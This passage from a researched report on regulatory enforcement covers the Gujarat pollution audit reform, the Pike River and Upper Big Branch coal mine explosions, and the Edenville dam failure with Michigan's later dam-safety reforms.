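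The two explanations fit together because the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violators. Suppose, for illustration, that a closure costs a plant $20,000, and that 5 percent of inspections lead to closure at plants slightly over the limit and 70 percent at plants far over it. Each inspection then adds $1,000 to the expected penalty of a slight violator and $14,000 to that of an extreme one. A program that selects plants at random will spend many of its inspections on plants that face only a small expected penalty.

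Duflo and colleagues built a statistical model of the board's decisions to estimate the value of its judgment. In their simulations, inspections that the board assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This supports letting experienced inspectors choose their own targets, although the result depends on how well the model describes the behavior of the board and the plants.

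The board's choices of which plants to inspect were better than chance, but the researchers found that its information about pollution was still poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The audit reform supplied some of the missing information, and plants that expected the board to receive it had a reason to clean up. Honest audits should have made little difference to the worst polluters if inspectors had already known which plants they were.

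### Visits, information and penalties

The two experiments suggest that a check changes a firm's behavior when it is likely to uncover something that the regulator will punish. They do not clearly show that independent auditors work and government inspectors don't. Neither experiment greatly increased compliance with the legal limits, and the audit reform was effective at the dirtiest plants because a government agency was known to punish them. OSHA's random inspections, most of which led to a fine, did reduce injuries. In their lecture slides, Pande and Ryan (2023) cite both experiments when they criticize India's "large, infrequent penalties" as an inefficient way to cut pollution.

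Later trials in Gujarat support this interpretation. In one, plants installed devices that sent continuous readings to the board but did not change their behavior. 3ie (2020) offers one possible reason, which is that the board could not yet punish anyone on the basis of those readings.

The researchers then ran another trial in Surat among 344 plants that already had the monitors. They randomly assigned half of them to an emissions market, in which plants need permits for the particles they release, so every additional kilogram costs them money. J-PAL reports that these plants emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the others, and Down To Earth's *Can pollution markets work?* puts their compliance with the law at 99 percent. Since both groups had monitors, the improvement must have come from the market rules, which made moderate pollution expensive as well as extreme pollution.

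### What became of the audit reform

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and independent re-checks in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission, which came only in 2015. That year the board introduced software that assigns auditors to plants automatically, so neither the plant nor an official can choose the auditor. Random assignment was still in use in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), and India's national auditor, the CAG, found in 2022 that the board was still assigning auditors every year.

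The board did not keep the re-checks when the experiment became policy. 3ie found that, as of 2019, board officials were reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending engineers to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the board had adopted only the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects that money, staffing and the influence of existing auditors played a part. The omission matters because the 80 percent fall in false reports came from the whole package of changes. Random assignment removes the auditor's need to win the plant's business, but without re-checks an auditor can still skip the measurements or take a bribe with little risk of being caught.

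Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied Gujarat's scheme but did not adopt it, partly because their states had no system of private auditors to reform. In August 2025, India's central government issued national Environment Audit Rules, which assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules leave gaps in authority and transparency that could undermine the auditors' credibility.

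### From pollution to accidents

Pollution is unusually easy to audit because one engineer can measure the smoke in a chimney and another can measure it again ten days later. Nobody can measure the chance that a dam will fail next year, so an auditor who judges a safety case, the firm's documented argument that its installation is safe enough to operate, gives a professional opinion with which a second expert may disagree in good faith. A regulator would rarely learn who had been right, and would therefore find it hard to pay such auditors for accuracy.

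Parts of a safety audit produce numbers that somebody else can verify, such as the thickness of a pipe wall, the pressure at which a relief valve opens or the water pressure inside a dam. Random re-checks of these numbers could work much as they did in Gujarat. A regulator can also choose and pay the auditor whether or not the risk is measurable. The same conflict of interest arises when a dam's owner pays for the certificate that the dam is stable, and it may be worse there because a vague judgment is easier to distort than a pollution reading.

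However, random assignment would be harder to organize at complex sites. A new auditor may need months to understand a refinery, and only a few engineers may be qualified to inspect it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors should stay with a firm for more than a year when learning about it is costly. They studied small and medium-sized plants, mostly in textiles, and caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

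The evidence for letting inspectors choose their targets is also weaker when the aim is to prevent accidents. The Gujarat board could look at a plant's past pollution readings, and a very dirty plant usually stayed dirty long enough for inspectors to find it, but a plant close to an explosion may look much like a safe one. Reserving severe penalties for extreme violations is riskier for accidents too, because the regulator may discover how serious a violation was only after people have died.

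## The Pike River and Upper Big Branch coal mine explosions

Two coal mine explosions in 2010 each killed 29 miners. The first was on April 5 at Upper Big Branch in West Virginia, where federal inspectors enforced detailed rules and one of them had been underground that day. The second was on November 19 at Pike River in New Zealand, where the law relied mainly on a general duty and the government employed two mining inspectors. Official inquiries in both countries examined the regulator as well as the company, so they provide a good record of how each regime worked in the years before the explosion.

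Both explosions began with methane, a gas that coal releases when miners cut it. Methane is explosive when it makes up roughly 5 to 15 percent of the air, so a mine needs enough fresh air to keep it well below 5 percent.

### How New Zealand lost its mining rules

Until 1992, a specialist inspectorate in New Zealand followed each coal mine from its license application to its closure. *The regulators*, part of the Royal Commission's official report on the Pike River explosion, describes how new laws split this work among separate agencies. The ministry that approved Pike River's mining permit in 1997 focused on the economic benefits and did not consult the Department of Labour, which was responsible for safety. The Department of Conservation, by contrast, took part in six years of detailed assessment of the mine's effects on the land above it, negotiated detailed controls and then met the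 company regularly. A safety inspector first visited in early 2007, when the company had already settled the mine's design and was digging the access tunnel.

The Health and Safety in Employment Act 1992 followed the Robens approach. Employers had to take "all practicable steps" to keep workers safe and had to deal with serious hazards in a set order. When the act came into force, the government repealed the existing regulations, including special mining rules that drew on the experience of past disasters. According to the Pike River Royal Commission's *Proposals for reform*, this left mine operators and inspectors "in limbo".

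The Pike River Royal Commission's *Major change is required* states that the Robens committee wanted its broad duties to be supported by detailed guidance in regulations and codes of practice, a role for workers in designing and monitoring safety policies, and a regulator responsible only for health and safety. New Zealand adopted the duties but largely neglected the rest. The Department of Labour also handled employment relations, put little emphasis on worker participation, and never issued an approved code of practice for underground coal mining. The industry's association wrote some guidance, but the department did not endorse it.

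New mining regulations in 1999 set detailed requirements for common hazards such as methane, but many of them obliged the employer only to take all practicable steps to comply. The commission thought this wording made no sense for a fixed requirement such as a second way out of the mine. A mine either has a usable second exit or it doesn't, but under this wording an operator without one could argue that it had taken all practicable steps to provide it.

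### Two inspectors and an unsuitable exit

By 2010 the department's two mining inspectors covered underground coal mines, other mines and quarries. Both held mine managers' certificates, but the department had not trained them to audit a company's safety system or to look for trends in its data. Another ministry stopped inspecting electrical equipment at the start of 2009, and nobody took over. In February 2010 a steering group warned senior officials that the inspectorate lacked capacity and that another mining disaster was possible. The group asked for a third inspector, and the department refused.

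The shortage extended beyond mining. The department had 0.8 general safety inspectors for every 10,000 employees, while the worst-staffed Australian jurisdiction had almost 20 percent more. It spent about 19 Australian dollars per employee on safety regulation in 2008–09, compared with an average of 30 in Australia.

Inspectors visited Pike River every quarter from 2007, about as often as US law requires for a full inspection of an underground coal mine, but their enforcement was weak. Departmental policy favored negotiated agreements over formal sanctions, and the inspectors supervised Pike lightly because officials assumed it was a "best practice" employer.

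Their handling of the emergency exit is the clearest example. In 2009 the company designated its main ventilation shaft as the second way out. Miners would have had to climb 110 meters of ladder, which was exhausting on a normal day and probably impossible in an emergency. An inspector told the mine manager in April 2010 that the shaft was unsuitable, although it technically complied with the rules. In August the department wrote to ask for a new exit "as soon as possible". The company replied in November that it would have one by mid-2011. The department considered this unsatisfactory, but it had done nothing more by the time the mine exploded.

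The lack of a second exit probably caused no deaths, because the men most likely died immediately or soon after the explosion. But it gave the department grounds to stop work. In September 2010 the company had started hydro mining, which cuts coal with high-pressure water jets, and the Royal Commission concluded that the department should have prohibited it until the mine had a suitable second exit. Hydro mining left a large cavity where methane collected, and a roof fall there could have pushed enough gas into the rest of the mine to fuel the explosion. Gas had also built up elsewhere, and investigators never established what ignited the gas that exploded. If that gas came from the cavity, prohibiting hydro mining because of the missing exit could have prevented the explosion.

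The two inspectors did not assess the company's own safety records, because they had no system, training or time for it. They were visibly dismayed when they saw examples at the commission's hearings. The commission blamed the department for failing to support the inspectors, rather than the inspectors themselves.

Parliament had little chance of noticing the problem. In its annual reports, the department expressed no concern about its ability to administer the law. The national safety strategy relied on injury rates, which are a very poor measure of the risk of an explosion.

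### The commission's verdict on the act

The Royal Commission concluded that the 1992 act remained "generally fit for purpose". The act gave employers the primary responsibility for safety, but it also required the regulator to take all reasonable steps to ensure that they complied. Officials had treated the employers' responsibility as a reason to do less to ensure compliance. The commission recommended early changes to the act on worker participation and the duties of company directors, but it aimed most of its criticism at the department and the missing regulations.

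The commission accepted a general duty as the foundation of regulation but thought that an underground coal mine also needed detailed rules and people able to enforce them. It wanted a ban on placing main ventilation fans underground, as Pike had done, and minimum requirements for gas monitoring. Companies would have to write plans for their main hazards, and inspectors would assess those plans before mining began. The commission also wanted workers' representatives to have the power to stop operations when workers were in immediate danger.

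### New Zealand's new regulator

In September 2011 the government set up a High Hazards Unit within the department. In May 2012 it announced an extra $37 million over four years to increase the number of field inspectors from 148 to 180. It also accepted the commission's proposal for a separate safety agency. That agency, WorkSafe New Zealand, opened in December 2013, when new mining regulations took effect. A ministerial taskforce judged the wider safety system more harshly than the commission had judged the act, and Parliament replaced the act with the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015. The new law kept a broad duty, now worded "so far as is reasonably practicable", and made directors personally responsible for checking that their company complies.

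Prosecution after the Pike River explosion achieved little. In 2013 a court fined the company and ordered it to pay NZ$3.41 million to the families and survivors, but it was in receivership and could not pay. Later that year, prosecutors dropped the charges against the company's former chief executive after an offer to pay the same sum. The Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that this arrangement was unlawful.

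WorkSafe has had a mixed record. The December 2019 eruption of the volcano on Whakaari (White Island) killed 22 people, most of them tourists. WorkSafe prosecuted tour operators and others, but an independent review found that WorkSafe's own oversight of visits to the island had fallen short of good practice.

In 2025 the government announced plans to focus the 2015 act on critical risks, reduce the duties of small low-risk businesses, and give firms more assurance that following an approved code is enough. It also told WorkSafe to put less emphasis on enforcement and more on advice. Wider use of approved codes would fill a gap that the Royal Commission identified. The move toward advice is harder to reconcile with the commission's findings, since the old department had let Pike River keep mining without a usable second exit because it preferred to negotiate.

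### Inspections at Upper Big Branch

American mining law gives mine operators less discretion. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 requires the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) to inspect every underground mine in its entirety at least four times a year. Mines that release a lot of methane also get spot inspections. Operators must follow detailed federal standards and obtain MSHA's approval for their ventilation and roof-support plans.

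Performance Coal, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, ran Upper Big Branch. In an internal review, MSHA (2012) counted six regular inspections, which were meant to cover the whole mine, and 46 spot inspections in the 18 months before the explosion. Inspectors missed parts of the mine during each regular inspection, and the explosion spread through areas they had missed in the last one. The agency's staff spent 2,682 hours inspecting the mine, and 31 inspectors and specialists issued citations or orders there.

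Over the 18 months, inspectors cited 684 violations, for which the agency proposed more than $1.3 million in penalties. In 2009 they issued 517 citations and orders, compared with 141 to 271 in each of the previous nine years. Forty-nine of the 517 were withdrawal orders for aggravated violations, which forced the company to clear miners from the affected area until it had fixed the problem. In the six months before the explosion, inspectors found aggravated violations more than nine times as often, per hour of inspection, as at other active longwall mines, where a machine shears coal from one long face.

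A withdrawal order normally affected one area or machine, so the rest of the mine could keep producing. Inspectors sometimes defined the area too narrowly. When the company failed to examine ventilation at two points, one inspector noted that methane could build up and ignite, but closed only those two points. Under MSHA's policy, he should have withdrawn miners from everywhere an explosion could reach.

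The fines were too small to deter much, even though inspectors were likely to visit and find violations. During the 18 months, the company paid $239,907 for 353 violations, or about $680 each. That is less than 20 cents for every ton of coal the mine produced in 2009 alone.

### How contested penalties delayed tougher sanctions

Mine operators can contest a citation before an independent commission, which delays payment until the case is settled. After three mine disasters in 2006, Congress and MSHA raised penalties, and the share of coal mine violations that operators contested rose from 9 percent of those cited in 2006 to 31 percent of those cited in early 2010. The number of coal violations awaiting a decision rose from 2,181 in January 2006 to 58,157 in April 2010. On the day of the explosion, Upper Big Branch had 366 unresolved violations, some dating from June 2006, with nearly $1.2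 million in proposed penalties.

Contesting citations also helped operators avoid one of MSHA's strongest sanctions. MSHA can issue a notice to a mine with a pattern of serious violations. If inspectors then find another serious violation within 90 days, they issue a withdrawal order. These orders continue until an inspection of the whole mine finds no serious violations. But when MSHA screened mines for such patterns, it counted only violations no longer under dispute.

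Upper Big Branch came close to this sanction once. In December 2007 MSHA warned the company that it had to cut its rate of serious violations by 30 percent in the next quarter. The rate fell by 51 percent, from 11.6 to 5.7 per 100 hours of inspection, and MSHA did not issue the notice. The warning may have reduced violations for a while, although the mine also had far fewer miners in 2008 than in 2007 or 2009. By 2009 serious neglect was much more common than before.

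A computer error then left eight citations out of the next relevant screening, in 2009. With those citations, the mine would have returned to the list of potential offenders unless MSHA had found mitigating circumstances. The error probably mattered less than it seems to, because a listed mine first received another warning and another chance to improve. No mine had faced the full sanction since Congress created it in 1977. MSHA first imposed it in April 2011, on two mines, and in 2013 changed its rules so that it could count contested violations and act without a prior warning.

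The district office also neglected other sanctions. It did not refer eight violations to headquarters as possible "flagrant" cases, and it did not investigate six in which managers might have knowingly broken the law. It was short of investigators, partly because it had sent some of them to help complete the quarterly inspections that Congress required. The agency met that requirement, but it did not have enough staff left to follow up the worst violations properly.

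### What the company hid

MSHA's accident investigators found that the company's staff on the surface routinely warned miners underground when an inspector arrived, which is illegal. Miners then corrected or hid hazards, and the company redirected fresh air to the section the inspector was about to visit. If they could not fix a problem in time, a foreman could stop production there so the inspector would not see normal working conditions. Five inspectors later told the internal review team that they had suspected such warnings, but none had cited the company for them. In October 2011, a jury convicted the mine's former security chief of lying to investigators about the practice.

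Managers kept two sets of books. Inspectors and miners could read the official examination book, but the company recorded some hazards only in its internal production reports. It also concealed injuries. A later audit found that the true rate of lost-time injury was 89 percent higher than the company had reported for 2008 and 76 percent higher for 2009.

Miners at Upper Big Branch who stopped work for safety reasons risked their jobs. When a foreman halted production to fix the ventilation, a witness heard Performance Coal's president threaten to get rid of the whole crew. MSHA ran an anonymous hotline but received no complaints about conditions underground at the mine in about four years. In their objection to the Robens report, Nichols and Armstrong argued that pressure to keep producing leads to danger, and their argument fits this mine well.

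### Whether better enforcement could have prevented the explosion

The explosion had three stages. First, a cutting machine with worn bits and seven missing water sprays struck sandstone and ignited a small amount of methane. About two minutes later the flame reached a larger pocket of gas, which had collected because a roof fall was restricting the airflow. The roof had fallen in a passage where the company had installed one row of extra supports instead of the required two. The gas explosion then ignited coal dust, which spread the blast through the mine and killed people as far as 5,000 feet away. Miners spread crushed rock dust to stop coal dust from burning, but the company had spread far too little.

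MSHA's internal review concluded that the company caused the Upper Big Branch explosion and found no evidence that the agency did. George Fesak, who led the review, said, "I don't really see where we caused that explosion" (GBH, *Mine Safety Agency Reports Failures Before Deadly Explosion*, 2012).

The labor secretary also asked for an independent assessment of the review. The four experts who wrote the Independent Assessment Panel's *An Independent Panel Assessment of An Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012) agreed that the company was to blame, but they asked whether better enforcement could have prevented the explosion. They concentrated on conditions that the company could not have hidden:

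- Inspectors could not have prevented the first ignition, because cutting bits and sprays can fail within a shift.
- They had been through the passage with the missing supports four times between December 2009 and the explosion, and should have noticed that a whole row was absent. Proper supports would have made the roof fall less likely, and with good airflow the methane would not have accumulated.
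- They had judged much of the rock dust by eye instead of taking samples, and had not returned to sample areas that were once too wet. Proper enforcement would have made the coal dust harmless or closed the mine.

The panel concluded that timely enforcement would have reduced the chance of the explosion and might have prevented it. This is compatible with the internal review, since a regulator can fail to prevent an explosion it did not cause. The argument is more convincing for roof supports, which stay in place after the inspector leaves, than for coal dust, which builds up again as mining continues. This company also had a habit of cleaning up just before inspections.

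In the four months before the explosion, even the company's official examination books included hundreds of entries about hazards that it had left uncorrected. Inspectors could have read these entries at any time but did not review them effectively.

MSHA traced many of these failures to inexperience. Budget cuts before 2006 had shrunk the workforce, and many experienced inspectors had left. The agency began hiring again after the disasters that year, but a new inspector needs about two years of training. All but one of the lead inspectors at Upper Big Branch had joined after those disasters, and the most experienced had worked for MSHA for 52 months. The agency had issued over 4,500 pages of instructions to its coal enforcement staff.

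MSHA had also lost track of a specific warning. After methane burst from the floor of the Upper Big Branch mine in 2004, the agency's engineers wrote memos on how to reduce the danger. The district was changing managers at the time and never required the company to add the advice to its ventilation plan, and the memos never reached the files that later reviewers used. Investigators believe the methane in the 2010 explosion came from the same fault zone.

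An inquiry for West Virginia's governor criticized the regulators more harshly than MSHA's own review did. Its report, *Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, 2011), called the explosion "a failure of basic coal mine safety practices". It concluded that MSHA "failed its duty as the watchdog for coal miners" (quoted in KUNC, *Report Blasts Massey for Deviance in Safety Culture*, 2011). The report also criticized the state's mine safety office, which was short of staff and money. But it held Massey's management ultimately responsible (EHS Today, *Report Slams Massey Energy for Its Role in Upper Big Branch*).

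Alpha Natural Resources, which bought Massey after the explosion, reached a $209 million settlement with federal prosecutors in December 2011. In 2015 a jury convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards. The offense was a misdemeanor, and the judge sentenced him to a year in prison.

### Comparing the two mines

| | Pike River | Upper Big Branch |
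|---|---|---|
| Rules | General duty, some mining regulations, no approved codes | Detailed standards and agency-approved plans |
| Inspectors | Two for all the country's mines and quarries | 31 inspectors and specialists issued citations or orders in 18 months |
| Inspections | Quarterly visits | Six regular inspections, with some areas missed, and 46 spot inspections in 18 months |
| Main response to faults | Negotiation and letters | Hundreds of citations, small fines, orders closing parts of the mine |
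| Warnings not used | The company's safety records | Hundreds of entries in the examination books |

Both regulators knew about a serious problem and did not stop the mine from operating. New Zealand's inspectors knew that Pike River's second exit was unsuitable. In West Virginia, MSHA's local ventilation supervisor organized a special inspection of Upper Big Branch in March 2010 and complained to Massey's corporate managers about continuing ventilation problems, less than three weeks before the explosion. Upper Big Branch had many more inspections than Pike River, but they did not make up for the lack of a sanction that Massey feared.

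Each inquiry recommended moving partway toward the other country's approach. New Zealand's commission asked for detailed rules and stronger inspection. The American panel suggested replacing some technical rules with performance standards and encouraging safety management systems. It also questioned the fixed quarterly inspections, because they prevented MSHA from concentrating on the worst mines. An inspector might have to check several hundred items on a visit, and the agency could not solve the problem by hiring because too few people had mining experience. Internal reviews of five earlier accidents had found many of the same lapses, and each time recommendations for more training and better guidance had followed.

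The panel also thought that MSHA's approval of mining plans could weaken an operator's sense of responsibility. Massey's engineers had submitted poor plans and relied on the agency's specialists to correct them. The Robens committee had similarly complained that people had come to see safety as the government's job. The panel suggested that operators should collect more of the safety data themselves, though it said MSHA would have to ensure that the data were accurate. This suggestion looks risky after Upper Big Branch, where the operator kept hazards out of the official books.

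The two explosions are good evidence that neither a broad duty nor a schedule of frequent inspections is enough alone, but they can't show which regime is safer overall. Investigators studied these mines because they exploded, and might find unread records and missed violations at other mines if they looked as thoroughly. The mines also differed in geology and mining method, and their owners differed in how far they deceived inspectors. No one knows how many explosions MSHA has prevented, but even at Upper Big Branch its inspectors forced the company to correct hundreds of hazards.

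### Do mine inspections save lives?

Federal statistics show that deaths in American coal mines fell from 3,242 in 1907, the worst year, to 260 in 1970 and 18 in 2009. They rose to 48 in 2010, partly because of the Upper Big Branch explosion. From 1970 to 2009 the death rate fell by more than 90 percent, from about 180 to about 13 per 100,000 miners. Congress had greatly strengthened the law in 1969, introducing four inspections a year at underground coal mines and fines for all violations.

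But the death rate had already fallen by about two-thirds between 1907 and 1969. Much of the industry also moved from underground to surface mining, which is less dangerous, and machines replaced many workers at the coal face. Better roof supports and medical care probably saved lives too. The trend alone isn't enough to separate the effect of inspections from these other causes.

In *Can Government Regulate Safety?* (1980), the political scientists Michael Lewis-Beck and John Alford tested whether the trend in the death rate changed after each major federal law. They found significant reductions after the 1941 and 1969 acts but not after the 1952 act. The 1941 reduction is puzzling if penalties are what matter, because that act let federal inspectors enter mines but gave them no power to enforce safety standards. Inspection and publicity may have been enough to change some mines, but the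 industry also changed in other ways during the war.

The economists Thomas Kniesner and John Leeth were more skeptical in *Data Mining Mining Data* (2004). They ran more than 200 versions of a statistical model of underground coal mines and used the one most favorable to MSHA. Even so, they concluded that miners' health would benefit more if the government spent some of the enforcement money on other health programs. However, every underground mine was already receiving regular inspections, so their data could show the effects of increasing or decreasing enforcement but not of ending it. MSHA also concentrates on dangerous mines, which can make inspections look less effective than they are.

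The evidence for publicity is better. After Upper Big Branch, Congress required companies registered with the US securities regulator to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these companies' mines with those of other owners. The requirement reduced citations by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, even though MSHA had already published the same records. Like OSHA's press releases, the disclosures depended on inspectors finding the violations first.

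Workers can also affect whether anyone reports a hazard. Alison Morantz, a member of the independent panel, found in *Coal Mine Safety: Do Unions Make a Difference?* (2013) that unionized underground coal mines had 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths than comparable non-union mines. Upper Big Branch was non-union. Other differences between union and non-union mines may explain some of the gap, but the finding supports the New Zealand commission's proposal to give workers' representatives a formal role in inspections.

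MSHA has since lost many of the inspectors it hired after the 2006 disasters. The Appalachian Citizens' Law Center, which represents miners, said in 2025 that the agency's coal enforcement staff had fallen by about half in a decade. The number of working coal mines also fell steeply over that period, so the number of inspectors per mine probably changed much less.

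## Dam safety in Michigan and in Britain

A dam can keep the same fault for decades, which gives inspectors many chances to find it. Yet inspectors missed serious faults dating from construction at both Edenville Dam in Michigan, which collapsed in May 2020, and Toddbrook Dam in England, which came close to collapse in August 2019. Nobody died at either. American regulators relied on orders to the dam's owner, while British law relies on state-approved engineers whose safety recommendations the owner must carry out.

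### Thirty years of orders about a spillway

Four dams from the 1920s held back a chain of lakes on the Tittabawassee River in central Michigan. Edenville was the third going downstream, and Sanford was the fourth. Both were mainly earth embankments with a gated concrete spillway, which lets floodwater past the dam. If more water arrives than the spillway can pass, the lake rises and can flow over the top of the embankment, which can quickly wash it away.

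States oversee more than 90 percent of American dams, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses most private hydroelectric ones. In Michigan, FERC regulates 99 dams and the state more than 1,000, according to *Michigan's dam problem* (2025), an article from the state's Department of Environment, Great Lakes, and Energy (EGLE).

FERC required Edenville to withstand the "probable maximum flood", roughly the worst flood that could occur at the site. Engineers had known since 1978 that the dam's spillways were too small for this, and studies between 1991 and 2013 confirmed it. FERC took over regulating the dam about three decades before it failed and pressed its owners to enlarge the spillways, which would have cost $5 million to $10 million. The last owner, Boyce Hydro, said it did not have the money.

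FERC later engaged five independent engineers to investigate the disaster. France, Alvi and colleagues (2022) agreed in *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* that the dams did not earn enough from electricity to pay for the work. This finding doesn't settle whether the owners could have raised the money elsewhere. The lakes increased property values for residents and tax revenue for counties, who contributed nothing to the dams' upkeep. When Edenville failed, the counties were arranging to buy all four dams through a local body, the Four Lakes Task Force.

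FERC could fine Boyce, make it drain the lake or revoke its license to generate power. All three would have reduced the income Boyce needed for the repair, and a larger fine has little effect on a firm that already cannot pay. Except in an emergency, FERC had no power to order a breach, which is a permanent gap in the dam so that it no longer holds back a lake.

The strict flood standard may have obscured the immediate danger. People involved with the dam believed that its spillways could pass about half of the probable maximum flood and that a larger flood was very unlikely. But a 2005 review put the capacity at roughly a 200-year flood. A flood at least that large has a 1 in 200 chance of occurring in any year and a 22 percent chance of occurring at least once in 50 years. France and colleagues suggest that a better understanding of this risk might have made the upgrade more urgent, and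 that owners who cannot afford to meet the full standard should improve their spillways in stages.

### Two state inspectors for 1,060 dams

FERC revoked the Edenville Dam's license in September 2018. The dam stopped generating power but still held back its lake, and the state became responsible for its safety. Michigan's flood standard was half as strict as FERC's, according to Bridge Michigan's *Who’s at fault for Midland dam failures?*. State officials also lacked important information about the dam, partly because FERC had classified the documents.

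Michigan had two inspectors and a manager for its 1,060 dams. It was supposed to inspect each dam every three to five years, or 106 to 177 inspections a year for each inspector. Contractors hired by the dam owners often did the inspections instead, which created the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat's pollution audits.

After the failure, the Association of State Dam Safety Officials reviewed Michigan's program and found a "culture of minimal enforcement" that had lasted for decades. Bridge Michigan reported that officials often avoided citing dam owners because a fine would leave them less money for repairs. The reviewers recommended 11 staff, including six engineers and two enforcement officers. They also recommended yearly inspections of high-hazard dams, whose failure would probably kill people, and an emergency fund for repairs that owners could not or would not make.

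By May 2020 the state had concluded that Edenville met the state's lower standard. But every study of the spillways' capacity before the failure had assumed that operators could raise the gates about 10 feet, high enough for water to flow freely beneath them. The original hoists could raise them only about 7 feet. Boyce had built an extra lifting frame, but after a test in June 2019 its engineers advised against using the frame because it could injure the operators or damage the gates. At the lake level reached in 2020, the smaller opening reduced the flow through the spillways by about 27 percent. Boyce planned to modify the hoists later that year.

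### The failure on May 19, 2020

Heavy but not extreme rain fell on the watershed from May 17 to 19, most of it within 18 hours on May 18. Rain this heavy is expected about once in 25 to 50 years. But the soil was already wet and in places still partly frozen, so about 35 percent of the rain ran off into the rivers, compared with 12 percent in a larger storm in 1986. This runoff caused a flood of a size expected once in 100 to 200 years.

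By about 3:30 p.m. on May 18, operators had opened all of Edenville's gates as far as they considered safe. The lake kept rising, and at about 1 a.m. the next day it passed its previous record, set in 1929.

Midland County's emergency manager was uneasy about the dam operator's reports. She began evacuating people during the night, when many volunteer firefighters were available to help. The dam's emergency plan was inconsistent, and on one reading she should have waited until the dam failed before evacuating anyone.

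At about 5:35 p.m. on May 19, a section of the embankment between 40 and 80 feet wide collapsed in less than ten seconds. The lake was still at least a foot below the top. The remaining wall of earth gave way 10 to 20 seconds later, and the lake poured through the gap. The water reached Sanford Dam, ran over its embankment from about 7:46 p.m. and began to breach it at about 8:20 p.m.

About 11,000 people had to leave their homes, and the flood damaged more than 2,500 structures. Bridge Michigan put the damage at $200 million, while Michigan Senate Democrats' *McMorrow bill calls for stronger regulations on Michigan dams* (2026) gives about $250 million. No deaths or serious injuries were reported. France and colleagues credit the early evacuation and think people might well have died if it had started only after the collapse.

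### Loose sand inside the embankment

The engineers concluded that the most plausible cause was static liquefaction, a sudden loss of strength in wet, loose sand. Sand supports a slope because its grains press against each other. When something disturbs loose sand, the grains tend to settle closer together. If the gaps between them are full of water that cannot escape quickly enough, the water pressure rises and pushes the grains apart. Engineers approximate the sand's strength as

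strength = (total pressure − water pressure) × friction coefficient.

Suppose the total pressure at some depth in the sand is 100 kilopascals, the water pressure is 40 and the friction coefficient is 0.6. The sand's strength is then 0.6 × (100 − 40), or 36 kilopascals. If the water pressure rises to 90, the strength falls to 6, and the sand can flow like a liquid. An earthquake can cause this by shaking the ground, but in static liquefaction a gradual change, such as a rising lake, may be enough.

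The builders of Edenville made this possible by not following their own specifications, which called for compacting the embankment in layers. They left parts of it as loose sand and made some of the slopes too steep. Later test drillings repeatedly found the loose sand, but the engineers responsible for the dam believed the builders had compacted it. They learned otherwise in 2005, when they reviewed old construction photographs.

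An inspector who walks along a dam can see a crack or a leak, but not whether the sand inside is loose. To find the weakness, somebody had to compare the drilling results with the design and calculate whether each part of the slope was stable. Engineers had done those calculations for only two cross-sections of an embankment about 6,000 feet long, and neither was in the part that failed. Liquefaction without an earthquake was more familiar to engineers who worked on mining waste dams, so few people responsible for water dams were looking for it.

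If engineers had calculated the stability of the section that failed, they would probably have told the owner to flatten or buttress the slope. France and colleagues believe that Boyce could have afforded this, because the owners had already made similar repairs elsewhere on the dam. For decades FERC had demanded larger spillways, which the owners could not afford, and nobody noticed that the slope also needed repair. FERC was still right to worry about the spillways, because larger ones would have kept the lake lower and almost certainly prevented the collapse in 2020, although the weak slope could still have failed in a bigger flood.

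In 2022 FERC began to require periodic reviews of a dam's design, construction and records in addition to physical inspections. France and colleagues recommend the same for state-regulated high-hazard dams, since most states still rely heavily on physical inspections.

### Was revoking the license a mistake?

The forensic team concluded that, with hindsight, FERC should not have revoked Edenville's license. The team thought FERC should instead have worked with Boyce and the Four Lakes Task Force on a plan to fix the spillways. Without the license, Boyce lost its income from the dam and could no longer release floodwater through the powerhouse. Bridge Michigan reported that such releases would have left the lake up to 0.8 feet lower when the dam failed, which might or might not have prevented the collapse.

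In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of sanctions, revoking a license is the last and most severe step. Revocation makes sense for a coal mine because a closed mine no longer puts miners at risk. At Edenville the danger came from the lake, which remained after the turbines stopped. Revocation also moved the dam to a regulator with weaker standards and fewer staff. Michigan had the power to order a breach, but officials were still evaluating the dam and had not yet established grounds for one.

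In FERC's defense, Boyce had failed to comply for years, and other owners might have ignored FERC's orders if it had never used its strongest sanction. The sale to the task force was also incomplete when the dam failed, so cooperation might not have enlarged the spillways in time. But a regulator needs a sanction that makes the dam safer, such as the power to drain or breach it, and money to do the work if the owner has none. France and colleagues recommend that every dam regulator have both.

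### Michigan's reforms

A state task force made 86 recommendations in early 2021. EGLE then increased its dam safety staff from two to eight and standardized its enforcement. The legislature provided $6 million for emergency work, according to EGLE's *Dam Safety Unit* (2025). But EGLE's *Planning to hold back dam disasters* (2026) reports that about 15 percent of the state's more than 160 high-hazard dams were still in poor condition or had no current rating in 2026.

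Michigan's dam safety chief told WCMU (2026), a public radio station, that officials could not change inspection intervals or flood standards without new legislation. A first attempt in 2021 failed. Counties, which own dozens of dams, later objected to the cost of complying. Lawmakers took up the issue again in the spring of 2026, when floods damaged several dams and nearly overwhelmed one at Cheboygan.

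In July they approved $4 million for emergency repairs, $5 million for state-owned dams, and four more dam safety staff. If the department fills those posts and keeps its existing eight staff, it will have slightly more people than the state officials' association recommended. Repairs and upgrades across Michigan's roughly 2,600 dams would cost about $1 billion.

On December 1, 2026, the Michigan House gave final approval to the second of two reform bills by 88 votes to 9, according to *Michigan dam safety reforms sent to Gretchen Whitmer for signature* (Hermani, 2026). The bills, which then awaited the governor's signature, would strengthen flood standards, require more inspections and make owners show that they can afford to maintain their dams. Most high-hazard dams in Michigan currently have to withstand only a 200-year flood, whereas the usual American standard is the full probable maximum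 flood.

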